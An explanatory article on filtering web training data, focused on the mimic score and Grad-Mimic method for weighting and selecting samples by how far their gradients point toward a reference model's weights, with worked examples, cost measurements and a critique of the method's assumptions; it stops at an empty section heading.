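# Scoring Training Data with a Reference Model's Weights, and the Risks of Filtering Web Data by Quality Proxies

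## What is data filtering, and what can a reference model add to it?

Data filtering is the step in building an AI model where developers choose which of the data they have collected the model will train on. It matters most for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that learn from huge quantities of text or captioned images. Most of this data comes from the open web, and there is too much for anyone to read, so developers use a program called a filter to make the selection. The full set of candidates is called the pool, and each item in it, either a document or an image with its caption, is a sample. The filter goes through the pool, keeps some samples and drops the rest. The share it keeps is its retention rate.

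### What a web crawl contains

Most pools start from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that has been copying the web since 2008 with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the whole collection at around 250 billion pages in late 2023. It grows every month, and the November 2026 archive alone holds 2.2 billion pages. Much of each new archive comes from addresses the crawler has visited before. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about a third of that month's 2.14 billion pages came from new addresses.

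*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sorted web domains by how many other well-linked domains link to them, and found that the two least-linked groups supplied about 70% of the pages with a reasonable amount of text. These are the sites of small businesses, local organisations and private people, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The paper also estimates, after correcting for the errors of AI detectors, that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. Most of a crawl is also no use for building an English-language model. In the raw sample that *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined, only 24.3% of pages passed an automatic check for English.

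Few developers publish how many documents remain after each stage of filtering, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the counts. The team began with 252.6 billion documents. Hand-written rules removed pages from spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or repeated text, and pages not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Two thirds of those were exact copies, and removing these and the near-copies left 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original number. A trained classifier then scored the remaining documents for quality. The main training run used text from 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those the team started with.

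### What one sample does to a model

Following a single sample through training helps explain why people discard so much data. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have billions of weights, but two are enough here. Suppose a model predicts a taxi fare by adding a fixed charge to a price per kilometre multiplied by the distance. The fixed charge and the price per kilometre are its weights, and both start at 1. The sample is a 2 km trip with a real fare of 5, but the model predicts 1 + 1 × 2 = 3.

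The loss is a number for how wrong the prediction was. With squared error, a common choice, it is (3 − 5)² = 4. The gradient is the vector saying how the loss changes as each weight changes. Raising the fixed charge a little lowers the loss at a rate of 4 per unit, and raising the price per kilometre lowers it twice as fast, because the trip was 2 km long. So the gradient is (−4, −8). Gradient descent, the standard way to train, takes a small step against the gradient. With a step size (the learning rate) of 0.05, the weights become

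$$(1,\,1) - 0.05 \times (-4,\,-8) = (1.2,\,1.4),$$

the prediction rises to 4, and the loss falls from 4 to 1.

Real training averages the gradients of a batch of samples before each step. Huang, Bilkhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sample Utility for Efficient Data Selection by Mimicking Model Weights*, the paper that proposed the mimic score, start from this plain kind of step. In symbols it comes to

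$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \frac{\eta}{b}\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_b).$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, η for the learning rate, b for the number of samples in the batch, and each g for the gradient of the loss on one of those samples. A language model differs only in what it predicts, which is a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The loss is larger when the model assigns a lower probability to the one that comes next in the text.

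Suppose a second record contains a typing error and lists the same 2 km trip with a fare of 1. The model's prediction of 3 is again off by 2, but in the other direction, and the gradient is (4, 8). Averaged with the first record's gradient, it gives zero, so the model learns nothing from the computation spent on the two samples. A correct record can also be a waste. If the model already predicts a fare exactly, the gradient is zero, which is roughly what happens with the hundredth copy of a web page. Errors on the web seldom cancel this neatly, but every sample takes about the same computation to process whether or not it helps. On a fixed compute budget, each useless sample therefore takes the place of a better one.

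### CLIP and DataComp

The largest experiments with the mimic score used captioned images and a kind of model called CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built the original at OpenAI and described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has two parts, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. Training takes a large batch of image-caption pairs (32,768 in the original) and adjusts the weights so that each image's vector points in the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from the other captions' vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The trained model can sort images into categories it wasn't specifically trained on by embedding the category names as text and picking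 the name whose vector is closest to the image's.

The captions come mostly from alt-text, the description that a web page attaches to an image for people who cannot see it. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) explain in *Who's in and who's out?* that alt-text makes poor training data because many sites omit it, many others fill it with words like "blank", and much of the rest is written for search engines. A trained CLIP model can be used to filter out poorly matched pairs. A pair's CLIP score is the cosine similarity between the model's embeddings of the image and its caption, and the filter drops every pair that scores below some threshold.

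It is hard to tell from ordinary model releases whether such a filter helps, because a new model usually changes in design, training and data at the same time. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark in which only the data varies. In its filtering track, all participants filter the same pool of image-text pairs from Common Crawl. They then train a CLIP model from scratch with the same code and settings, and test it on the same 38 image classification and image-text matching tasks. The benchmark comes in four sizes, with pools from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs.

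DataComp also fixes the number of samples the model sees, counting repeats. At the largest size, that number is 12.8 billion, the same as the number of samples in the pool, so a participant who keeps half the pool trains on that half twice, and one who keeps a quarter trains on it four times. A smaller selection therefore doesn't save compute, and is useful only if it produces a better model.

It can. At the largest size, a model that saw the whole pool once reached 72.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. The best filter kept 1.4 billion pairs, about a ninth of the pool, and the resulting model reached 79.2%. Part of that gain is by design, since the filter favoured images that resemble ImageNet's own. The average over all 38 tasks is the safer figure, and it rose by less, from 0.621 to 0.663. Cutting the pool at random did not help: the smaller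 the random subset, the worse the model. So the improvement came from *which* pairs stayed. (Even the "unfiltered" pool is not quite the raw web. The organisers had already run classifiers over it to take out sexually explicit images and offensive text, though Hong and colleagues found that many explicit images got through.)

### Scores that stand in for usefulness

Albalak and colleagues split any method of selecting data into a function that gives each sample a score and a mechanism that turns the score into a decision. The mechanism is usually just a threshold or a top percentage. The families of filter differ in how they compute the score.

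- Hand-written rules check for features that a person can spell out, such as a caption of more than two words.
- A quality classifier is a small model that developers train to tell "good" example documents from ordinary web text, and its output ranks the pool.
- Loss-based scores use how badly a model predicts a sample, often compared with how badly a reference model does. A reference model is an already trained model that helps to judge samples for a new one.
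- Gradient-based scores use the direction in which a sample would push the weights, and compare it with a direction that there is some reason to want.

The CLIP score belongs nearest the classifiers, though it grades the match between image and caption and needs no set of good examples.

None of these numbers measures what developers want to know, how the sample would change the finished model. Measuring that directly would mean training the model twice, once with the sample and once without. A single run at DataComp's largest size took Gadre and colleagues 81 hours on 512 graphics processors, and there are 12.8 billion samples to test. The effect of a sample also depends on what else is in the set, since a second copy of a page adds less than the first. Every practical filter therefore ranks samples by a quality proxy, a measurable score used in place of the effect on the finished model.

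Developers can reasonably choose different quality proxies, and the choice changes which data they keep. FineWeb and C4 are two widely used public collections of web text, each with its own filtering rules. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that, among crawled pages that pass the check for English, 33.2% survive FineWeb's rules and 46.8% survive C4's. The gap is much wider for real technical documentation, where FineWeb's rules keep 0.3% and C4's keep about half, so the difference isn't only that FineWeb is stricter overall. A developer who picks one rule set over the other is also deciding how much technical documentation to keep, quite possibly without knowing it.

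A proxy can be judged by whether a high score predicts a better model and by what the filter removes. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other, and even a proxy that works may work for an unexpected reason. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that filtering with a classifier improved models on standard tests but often made them worse at predicting the documents used as examples of quality. Hong and colleagues found that CLIP filtering removed material about LGBTQ+ people and non-Western countries at higher rates, and that some of the groups it affected most were already scarce in the pool.

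### Open weights, closed data

Companies publish the weights of many strong models but keep the training sets private, so other developers usually can't take the simplest course, which would be to train on the same carefully chosen data. OpenAI, for example, released CLIP's weights but never the 400 million image-text pairs it was trained on. Huang and colleagues call this an "access asymmetry" and make it the main practical argument for their method.

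The evidence for the asymmetry is good. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the official documentation of 41 language-model releases. Of the 27 that offered weights but little else, one met the standard for naming its public data sets and none gave outsiders enough to reproduce the training data. All 14 fully open releases did, but that contrast is partly true by definition, because access to data was one of the criteria for grouping the releases. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

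A model's published weights may hold usable information about its unpublished training data, because training on that data produced them. In the taxi example, suppose a company published finished weights of 2 for the fixed charge and 1.5 per kilometre but kept its trip records secret. From the starting point of (1, 1), the correct record pushes both weights up, toward the published values, while the mistyped record pushes both down, away from them. We can therefore tell the two apart without the company's records or a hand-checked set of trips. The mimic score applies this test to real models by measuring how far a training step on a sample would move the new model in the direction of the reference model's weights.

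The largest tests of the idea did not depend on the asymmetry. In their DataComp experiments, Huang and colleagues used as the reference a CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B, the 1.4 billion pairs kept by the benchmark's best filter. The list of those pairs is public, and they were chosen partly by CLIP score.

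## How do a model's weights yield a score for each sample?

Huang and colleagues posted their paper on the mimic score online in January 2025, and a revised version appeared in 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They use the score in a two-stage method called Grad-Mimic. During training, Grad-Mimic gives higher-scoring samples more influence on each step. After training, it turns the recorded scores into a filter that developers can use to choose data for a later model.

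### From two sets of weights to a score

The calculation needs the weights of the reference model, θ_ref, which stay fixed, and the weights of the model in training at step t, θ_t. Subtracting one from the other gives the target vector,

$$v_t = \theta_{\text{ref}} - \theta_t,$$

which points from the new model's current weights to the reference model's. It changes at every step, because θ_t does. The mimic score of sample i is the length of its negative gradient projected onto the target vector:

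$$m_{i,t} = \frac{\langle -g_{i,t},\, v_t\rangle}{\lVert v_t\rVert}.$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The minus sign appears because training steps go against the gradient. A positive score means a small step on this sample alone would move the new model closer to the reference weights, and a negative score means it would move the model further away. Huang and colleagues assume only that the reference model has a lower loss than the new model.

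Suppose again that a model has two weights, currently at (0, 0). The reference model's weights are at (3, 4), so the target vector is (3, 4) and its length is 5. Sample A has a negative gradient of (2, 1). The dot product is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 2. The table adds two more samples, and its last column shows each sample's share of the next update under the weighting rule described below.

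| Sample | Negative gradient | Length | Cosine with target vector | Mimic score | Weight at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 0.89 | 2.0 | 0.94 |
| B | (1, −1) | 1.41 | −0.14 | −0.2 | 0.01 |
| C | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Sample C points exactly at the reference weights but scores only a quarter of what A does, because its gradient is short. The score is the gradient's length multiplied by the cosine, so it depends on length as well as direction. There is a case for this during training, because a short gradient usually means the model already predicts the sample well and has little left to learn from it. The case is weaker when a developer uses the scores to decide which data to keep, since a sample the model learned early may still be a good one.

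*GradAlign* (2026) directly compares the two options in a related setting. It selects problems for training a language model by reinforcement learning, and compares each problem's gradient with one from a small validation set. When the rewards were noisy, cosine similarity, which ignores length, separated clean samples from corrupted ones better than the dot product did, and led to a better model. This is only a hint about the mimic score, because the target direction and the kind of training were both different, but it would be easy to test both options on the mimic score itself.

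### Reweighting each batch

In ordinary training every sample in a batch of b has the same weight, 1/b. Grad-Mimic replaces this with a weight that depends on the score, using the softmax function:

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{e^{m_{i,t}/\tau}}{e^{m_{1,t}/\tau} + e^{m_{2,t}/\tau} + \dots + e^{m_{b,t}/\tau}}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{b} w_{i,t}\, g_{i,t}.$$

The weights in each batch add up to 1. The developer chooses the temperature τ, which sets how strongly the weights favour high scorers. At τ = 0.5, sample A gets 94% of the update. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model moves to about (0.19, 0.09), and its distance to the reference weights falls from 5 to 4.81. An ordinary step moves it to (0.11, 0.01), at a distance of 4.92. Some of the extra progress comes from taking a longer step, because A and B partly cancel in the plain average, while B has little effect in the weighted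 one. Softmax weights are always positive, so a sample with a bad score still pulls the model slightly the wrong way.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score in a batch leaves the weights unchanged. This is useful because the gradients of different samples have a lot in common. *LESSER* (2026), a paper on choosing fine-tuning data for language models, reports a median cosine similarity of 0.81 between the gradients of two random batches of 128 samples, across 20 combinations of model and task. If we split each sample's gradient into the batch average and the sample's deviation from it, the average adds the same amount to every score, so only the deviations affect the weights.

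The drawback is that a sample's weight depends on the other samples in its batch. C has a weight of 0.05 in the batch above, but removing A would raise it to 0.80 without changing C's gradient or score.

The sample weights also depend on the temperature τ. At τ = 1 the three weights are 0.75, 0.08 and 0.17, and at τ = 0.05 sample A gets almost all the weight. A very high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, as in ordinary training. Because the formula divides the score by τ, a model whose gradients are ten times shorter needs a temperature ten times lower to produce the same sample weights. There is therefore no reason to expect one temperature to suit every model.

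Huang and colleagues tried several temperatures. In one test, they gave wrong labels to 30% of the images in five small image-classification data sets, then trained only the final layer of an image model. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 raised accuracy by 1.5 points on Flowers102 (photographs of flowers) and by 0.3 points or less on three other sets, but lowered it by half a point on DTD (textures). Every setting gave higher accuracy than ordinary training, and they conclude that lower temperatures generally work better.

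The small CLIP runs don't show the same pattern. When the target vector came from the image encoder, the average score over DataComp's 38 tasks stayed between 0.144 and 0.146 for temperatures from 0.05 to 0.5. At 0.03 it fell to 0.133, barely above the 0.131 of ordinary training. With the text encoder, the highest temperature scored best. So the method seems to tolerate a wide range of temperatures, as long as a few samples don't dominate the batch.

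The mimic score uses the plain gradient, but the image-classification runs used AdamW, a standard optimiser that rescales the step for each weight according to that weight's recent gradients. The library paper *dattri-LLM* (2026) treats this rescaling as a separate calculation, needed to convert a sample's gradient into the update it would actually cause. A sample's plain gradient step can therefore point toward the reference weights while its actual update moves the model in a somewhat different direction.

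### From scores to a filter

Grad-Mimic saves a sample's normalised score (the softmax weight) each time it processes that sample. In the image-classification experiments, each sample received one score per pass through the data, for five or ten passes. Raw scores from different points in training would be hard to compare because gradients change as the model learns. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reuses the formula to estimate which mixture of data a published model was fine-tuned on, and it also rescales the scores within each step before combining them.

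The second stage turns each saved score into a vote to keep or drop the sample. There are three ways to do it:

- **Threshold.** Keep the sample if its normalised score is above 1/b, the weight it would have had in ordinary training.
- **Clustering.** Let an algorithm split the scores into two groups, and keep the samples in the higher one.
- **Top k percent.** Rank the samples by score and keep a fixed share, which suits a developer with a fixed training budget. The DataComp experiments used this one.

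The threshold is relative to the batch. The weights in a batch always average 1/b, so unless all the scores are equal, some samples fall below it however good the batch is. The number that fall below it depends partly on the temperature. In the batch of A, B and C, a raw score has to be above 1.48 to pass at τ = 0.5, while at a very high temperature it only has to be above the batch average of 0.77. Ranking is also relative, by design. Clustering can adapt to the number of bad samples, but the simplest version, k-means with two clusters, always returns two groups, even if none of the samples are bad.

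A single vote is unreliable because it depends on which other samples are in the batch. C fails the threshold in the batch of three (0.05 against 1/3) but passes once A is removed (0.80 against 1/2). The batches differ on each pass through the data, so combining votes from several passes reduces some of this chance variation. Grad-Mimic combines them with a label model rather than a majority vote. A label model is a statistical model that estimates how reliable each voter is and weights the votes accordingly. It comes from *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), a system for labelling data with many rough rules of unknown accuracy. Grad-Mimic treats each pass as one of these rules.

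Ratner and colleagues estimate how accurate the voters are without knowing the right answers, using how often the voters agree with each other. Suppose that one voter is right 90% of the time and two others 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The accurate voter agrees with each of the others on 66% of samples (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), while the two weaker ones agree with each other on only 58%. If we assume that all three do better than chance, only one set of accuracies fits these agreement rates, so we can calculate the accuracies from them. Suppose the accurate voter would then keep a sample that the other two would drop. A majority vote would drop it, but weighting the votes by accuracy gives a 62% chance that the sample is good, if good and bad samples are equally common, so the weighted vote keeps it.

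Huang and colleagues compared the methods on six image sets in which half the labels were wrong. They scored each one by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a method finds most of the wrong labels without flagging many correct ones.

| Image set | Majority vote | Snorkel | FlyingSquid | UWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 90.1 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR100 | 90.2 | 96.2 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
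| STL10 | 91.3 | 95.3 | 97.3 | 98.9 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 90.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| Flowers102 | 93.5 | 97.1 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| DTD | 89.4 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 92.6 |

FlyingSquid and UWS are later label models of the same general kind. All three beat majority voting on every set, usually by four to eight points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the gradient being noisy at any one moment and a sample's usefulness changing as the model learns. A majority vote gives misleading passes as much weight as informative ones.

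Ratner and colleagues work out conditions under which a simple majority vote does just as well as Snorkel's label model. On *ORCAS-I* (2022), a data set of search queries labelled by what the user wanted, majority voting did slightly better, with an average F1 of 77.1 compared with 75.0 for the label model. The data set's creators chose the majority vote, partly because its results are easier to explain.

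Combining votes also cannot correct a mistake that all the votes share. Inferring accuracy from agreement rates works because different voters make different mistakes, but in Grad-Mimic every vote comes from the same training run and the same reference model. If a good sample scores badly because the reference model's weights lie in the wrong direction for it, it will probably score badly on every pass. The label model cannot distinguish five votes that share a mistake from five accurate votes. Ratner and colleagues describe ways to detect voters that copy one another, but these help little when all the votes agree.

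Combining the votes takes very little time. Snorkel did it in 0.84 seconds for the 50,000 images of CIFAR100. When the label model was fitted to a random 0.5% of the samples (about nine images for DTD), it did about as well as with the full set on five of the six data sets. On the sixth, Flowers102, F1 fell from 97.4 to 86.7.

### Why one layer is enough

In practice, Huang and colleagues calculate the score from a single layer, usually the last, so θ_ref, θ_t and g in the formula refer only to that layer. For CLIP, this layer is a 3,072 by 768 matrix, which holds about 2.4 million of the model's roughly 150 million weights. When all the layers are being trained, the resulting sample weight still scales the sample's contribution to the update of every layer.

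The reason they give is that later layers hold richer information. They tested this by taking the target vector from each of the last five layers of a 12-layer image model. The last layer gave the highest accuracy on all four data sets, but its lead over the next best layer was 0.9 points on DTD and 0.3 or less on the rest. That is small beside the variation from other causes. In a separate test with reference models trained from five different random seeds, accuracy on DTD ranged from 50.7% to 53.5%. The safest reading is that any of these late layers will do, which makes the last one a sensible default. (They did not include the first seven layers in the comparison.)

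CLIP has two last layers, one in the image encoder and one in the text encoder, and the choice between them made more difference here. The best small run using the image encoder averaged 0.146, and the best using the text encoder averaged 0.139.

Other methods also save memory and computation by using gradients from a single layer. *LESSER* selects data with gradients from the output layer, and *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) computes per-sample gradients for only the last layer.

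### The cost of separate gradients

The score requires a gradient for each sample, which ordinary training never produces because it uses only their sum. In the earlier taxi example, the correct record had a gradient of (−4, −8), which is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, −4, multiplied by the inputs, (1, 2), where the 1 belongs to the fixed charge. A neural network layer has many inputs and outputs, so its gradient for a sample is a matrix containing the product of every input with the slope of the loss with respect to every output.

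A graphics processor can add up these matrices for a whole batch in one large multiplication. Getting a separate matrix for each sample is slower. *ZEMA* (2026), a paper on an optimiser that also needs separate gradients, explains that the processor has to stop at the boundary of every sample and, in the most literal implementation, write out a full matrix each time. The CLIP runs had 4,096 samples in a batch, so writing out a matrix of 2.4 million entries for each sample takes about 39 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

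There are cheaper ways. *Traceprop* (2026) describes how to save a layer's inputs and output slopes during a normal backward pass and build each sample's gradient from them afterwards. The results matched gradients computed one sample at a time. The mimic score doesn't even need the finished matrix, only its dot product with the target vector. *dattri-LLM* calculates dot products between gradients directly from the saved parts, and the same algebra works here. If V is the target vector arranged as a matrix, x the inputs and δ the output slopes, then

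$$\langle -g,\, V\rangle = -\,\delta^{\top} V x.$$

In the taxi example, the published weights were (2, 1.5), so the target vector is (1, 0.5). Its dot product with the inputs is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and multiplying that by 4 gives 8, the same as the dot product of (4, 8) and (1, 0.5). Dividing 8 by the target vector's length gives the correct record a mimic score of about 7.2, while the mistyped record scores about −7.2.

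Real models are more complicated. *Sven* (2026) points out that a transformer applies the same layer at many positions in each sample, so the gradient is a sum of such products, one for each position. CLIP's loss also compares each image with the other captions in the batch, so a pair's gradient depends on the other pairs even before the softmax is applied.

The cost that Huang and colleagues measured is considerable. They timed one batch under ordinary training and under five methods of weighting or selecting samples:

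| Method | Seconds per batch | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.031 | 3,374 |
| Gradient length only (GraNd) | 0.669 | 3,968 |
| Grad-Mimic | 0.671 | 3,968 |
| Excess loss (Rho-Loss) | 1.223 | 3,734 |
| Gradients from a validation set | 1.738 | 4,116 |
| Gradients from another training batch (AGRA) | 1.775 | 4,116 |

Huang and colleagues call Grad-Mimic's computational overhead minimal in their abstract. This is fair in comparison with GraNd, which also needs separate gradients but no reference model, because using the reference model's weights adds 0.002 seconds. But a batch takes about 22 times as long as in ordinary training. Grad-Mimic is faster than the other methods in the table that use extra data or a reference model. It needs more memory than Rho-Loss, though Rho-Loss could lose that advantage if its reference model were much larger.

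The timings probably depend a good deal on the code. Rho-Loss needs each sample's loss under two models, which takes forward passes but no separate gradients. An ordinary training step already includes a forward pass and took 0.031 seconds, so an extra pass through a reference model of the same size should not raise the total to 1.223 seconds. More efficient code might make both Rho-Loss and Grad-Mimic much faster.

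In the larger CLIP experiment, Grad-Mimic needed 20.7% fewer training steps than ordinary training. It would also save time only if each step took at most 26% longer than an ordinary one. The dot-product shortcut might make that possible, but at the speeds in the table, the slower steps would add many times more time than the reduction in steps saves.

Grad-Mimic also needs a training run on the pool before it can build the filter. In the DataComp experiments, Huang and colleagues trained one CLIP model to collect the scores and then a second one on the selected data. Computing CLIP scores takes only one pass of an existing model over the pool. The extra compute for a mimic-score filter makes more sense if several later models will use the same selection, or if the first run was going to happen anyway.

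The subtraction in the target vector also requires the reference model and the new model to have the same architecture, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The DataComp experiments used a CLIP ViT-B/32 model as the reference, so the new models had to be ViT-B/32 too. A larger published model such as ViT-L/14 can't serve as the reference for a smaller one without some way to translate between their weights. Huang and colleagues leave this to future work and list some candidates, such as learning a projection from one set of weights to the other. For a specialised subject with no good published model, they suggest first training a reference model on a small, clean data set, but collecting and checking that data is part of the work that published weights were supposed to save.

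## Why should the direction toward another model's weights say anything about data?

The mimic score is based on the assumption that moving toward the reference model's weights is an improvement because that model has a lower loss. This is easy to accept for the taxi model, which has two weights and one good setting for them. But large networks have many good settings, and we can't infer the loss on the way to one of them from the low loss once there.

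### What the theorem proves

Huang and colleagues offer a theorem that compares one Grad-Mimic step with one ordinary step from the same weights. They write θ* for the weights with the lowest possible loss, ε for the distance between these and the reference weights, and κ for the length of the longest gradient. If w lists the softmax weights of the samples and u lists the equal weights of ordinary training, the theorem comes to

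$$\lVert\theta^{\text{mimic}}_{t+1}-\theta_*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert\theta^{\text{plain}}_{t+1}-\theta_*\rVert^2 - \eta\left[\,2\tau\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert w-u\rVert^2 - 4\varepsilon\kappa - \eta\kappa^2\right].$$

The Grad-Mimic step ends closer to the optimum whenever the bracket is positive. The first term is the benefit of reweighting. The second is the progress lost by aiming at the reference model instead of the optimum, and the third allows for overshooting when Grad-Mimic takes a longer step. The guarantee therefore requires a small learning rate, small gradients and a reference model close to the optimum.

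In the earlier batch of three samples, the model was at (0, 0), the reference was at (3, 4), and the longest gradient had a length of 2.24. At τ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the bracket is 2.78 − 8.94ε − 0.5. This is positive only if the optimum lies within about 0.25 of the reference, a twentieth of the distance from the model to the reference. At τ = 0.05, the first term drops to 0.33, and the theorem gives no guarantee even if the reference is the optimum. The bound is very conservative, though, and a step can be good without meeting the theorem's condition. At τ = 0.5, the Grad-Mimic step ends closer than the ordinary one to every point whose two coordinates add up to more than about 0.2.

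A more serious limitation is that the proof never uses the fact that the optimum, θ*, has a low loss. It compares how far the two steps end from the reference, then corrects for the gap between the reference and θ*. The same inequality therefore holds with any point near the reference in place of θ*, including the weights of a bad model. The result is only interesting if the reference lies near the optimum, which the theorem assumes without proof.

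The theorem also covers only one step, after which the two runs have different weights and the comparison no longer applies. It is also about distance, and weights closer to the right ones can have a higher loss. If the right taxi weights are 2 and 1.5, a 10 km trip costs 2 + 1.5 × 10 = 17. Weights of (2, 1.7) are 0.2 away from the right ones but predict 19, while weights of (1, 1.6) are about five times as far away and predict 17.

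### When both models use the same features

The assumption is most likely to hold when the new model and the reference share most of their network. In the main image-classification experiments, both start from ViT-B/16, an image model pretrained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet-21k. This network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features. Training changes only a final layer, which scores each class by multiplying the features by weights and adding the results.

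With the usual loss, this is a convex problem. On a straight line between any two settings of the weights, the loss never rises above the straight line drawn between its two end values. It follows that

$$\langle -\nabla L(\theta_t),\, v_t\rangle \;\ge\; L(\theta_t) - L(\theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

Let L be the loss on correctly labelled images. If the reference has a lower loss on these images than the new model, the right-hand side is positive, so a short step straight toward the reference lowers L. The inequality also holds for each image separately, where the right-hand side is the image's excess loss. Any image that the reference predicts better than the new model does must therefore have a positive mimic score. The inequality usually doesn't guarantee a positive score for an image with a wrong label, because a good reference gives that label a low probability.

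The two models' final-layer weights also correspond one to one, because each weight connects one feature to one class and both models have the same features and classes. Subtracting one set of weights from the other therefore compares each weight with its counterpart.

### When each model has its own arrangement

None of this applies to a CLIP model trained from scratch toward a public one. Each model learns its own features and stores them in hidden units, the intermediate numbers a network computes between its input and output. The order of these units is arbitrary.

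Two networks can have different weights and still give the same outputs. Consider a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its input weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by its output weight. The network adds the two results. Suppose the first unit has an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3, and the second has −1 and 1. An input of 1 gives an output of 6, and an input of −1 gives 1. If the units trade places, every output stays the same, but the list of weights changes from (2, 3, −1, 1) to (−1, 1, 2, 3), a Euclidean distance of about 5.1.

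Suppose a new model has weights (1.5, 2.5, −0.5, 0.5), close to the first arrangement, and a sample's negative gradient, (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), points straight toward that arrangement. The sample's mimic score is 1 if the reference model has the first arrangement and −0.44 if it has the second. The score therefore changes from helpful to harmful even though the two references behave identically.

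This freedom to reorder units is called permutation symmetry. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^55,109 equivalent orderings for ResNet50, a common image model, and explains that only the random seed determines which one a training run reaches. The single matrix that Grad-Mimic uses for CLIP has 3,072 rows, one per hidden unit, and they can be ordered in roughly 10^9,381 ways.

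The straight line between two good models can also pass through very bad ones. Halfway between the two arrangements of the tiny network, the weights are (0.5, 2, 0.5, 2), and the outputs are 2 and 0 instead of 6 and 1. Researchers measure this with the loss barrier, the highest loss along the line minus the average loss at its ends. Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts, then reordered the units of one to match the other. This removed the barrier for handwritten digits and for wide networks on CIFAR10, and cut it by 67% on ImageNet. They couldn't remove it early in training, when a model trained from scratch would first need the alignment.

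CLIP's encoders are usually transformers, which can differ in more ways than the order of their units. For example, one can rotate the vectors that pass between layers and adjust the weights to compensate, as Li and Shen (2026) describe in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. They measured a loss barrier of 6.57 along the straight line between two independently trained ViT-Base models on ImageNet. Guessing evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.9, so somewhere on that line the model is about as bad as a guess. Matching the weights without looking at the loss lowered the barrier only to 6.50, but learning the transformations from data lowered it to 0.82. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, had earlier found low-barrier paths between independently trained vision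 transformers and between GPT-2 language models. Separately trained transformers may therefore be much more alike than they appear when their raw weights are subtracted, as Grad-Mimic does.

These barriers don't prove that the mimic score fails for CLIP, because Grad-Mimic doesn't move the model's weights along the line to the reference. It uses that direction only to decide how much each sample counts, and every step is still a gradient step on real data. A meaningless direction would therefore weight the batch poorly, but it wouldn't necessarily ruin the model.

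The closest test on CLIP is less reassuring. Arithmetic on weight differences usually assumes that all the models share the same starting weights (*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, 2025). In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) tried this arithmetic on two CLIP models pretrained on different data. They fine-tuned the first model on a task and added the resulting change in its weights to the second model.

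| Task | Change in accuracy, weights added as they are | Change in accuracy, units reordered first |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −7.62 | +4.95 |
| DTD (textures) | −0.15 | +0.21 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | −5.39 | +1.10 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | −22.00 | +3.64 |

A direction that helped one CLIP model made the other worse on all four tasks, and reordering the units turned each loss into a gain. This test was harsher than the conditions in Grad-Mimic, because Rinaldi and colleagues added the whole change at once, across the whole model. But it suggests that raw weight directions transfer badly between CLIP models.

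Even if the mimic score works for CLIP, the reference may not be the reason. Up to division by the target vector's length, the score is

$$\langle -g,\theta_{\text{ref}}\rangle + \langle g,\theta_t\rangle,$$

and the second term doesn't involve the reference at all. It is high for samples that would shrink the layer's weights. If the reference had an unrelated arrangement, the first term could be mostly noise while the second still ranked the samples consistently. A simple control would be to shuffle the reference's hidden units, adjusting the neighbouring layers so that its behaviour stays the same, and run Grad-Mimic again. If the results didn't change, they couldn't depend on the particular arrangement of the reference's weights.

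### The seed test

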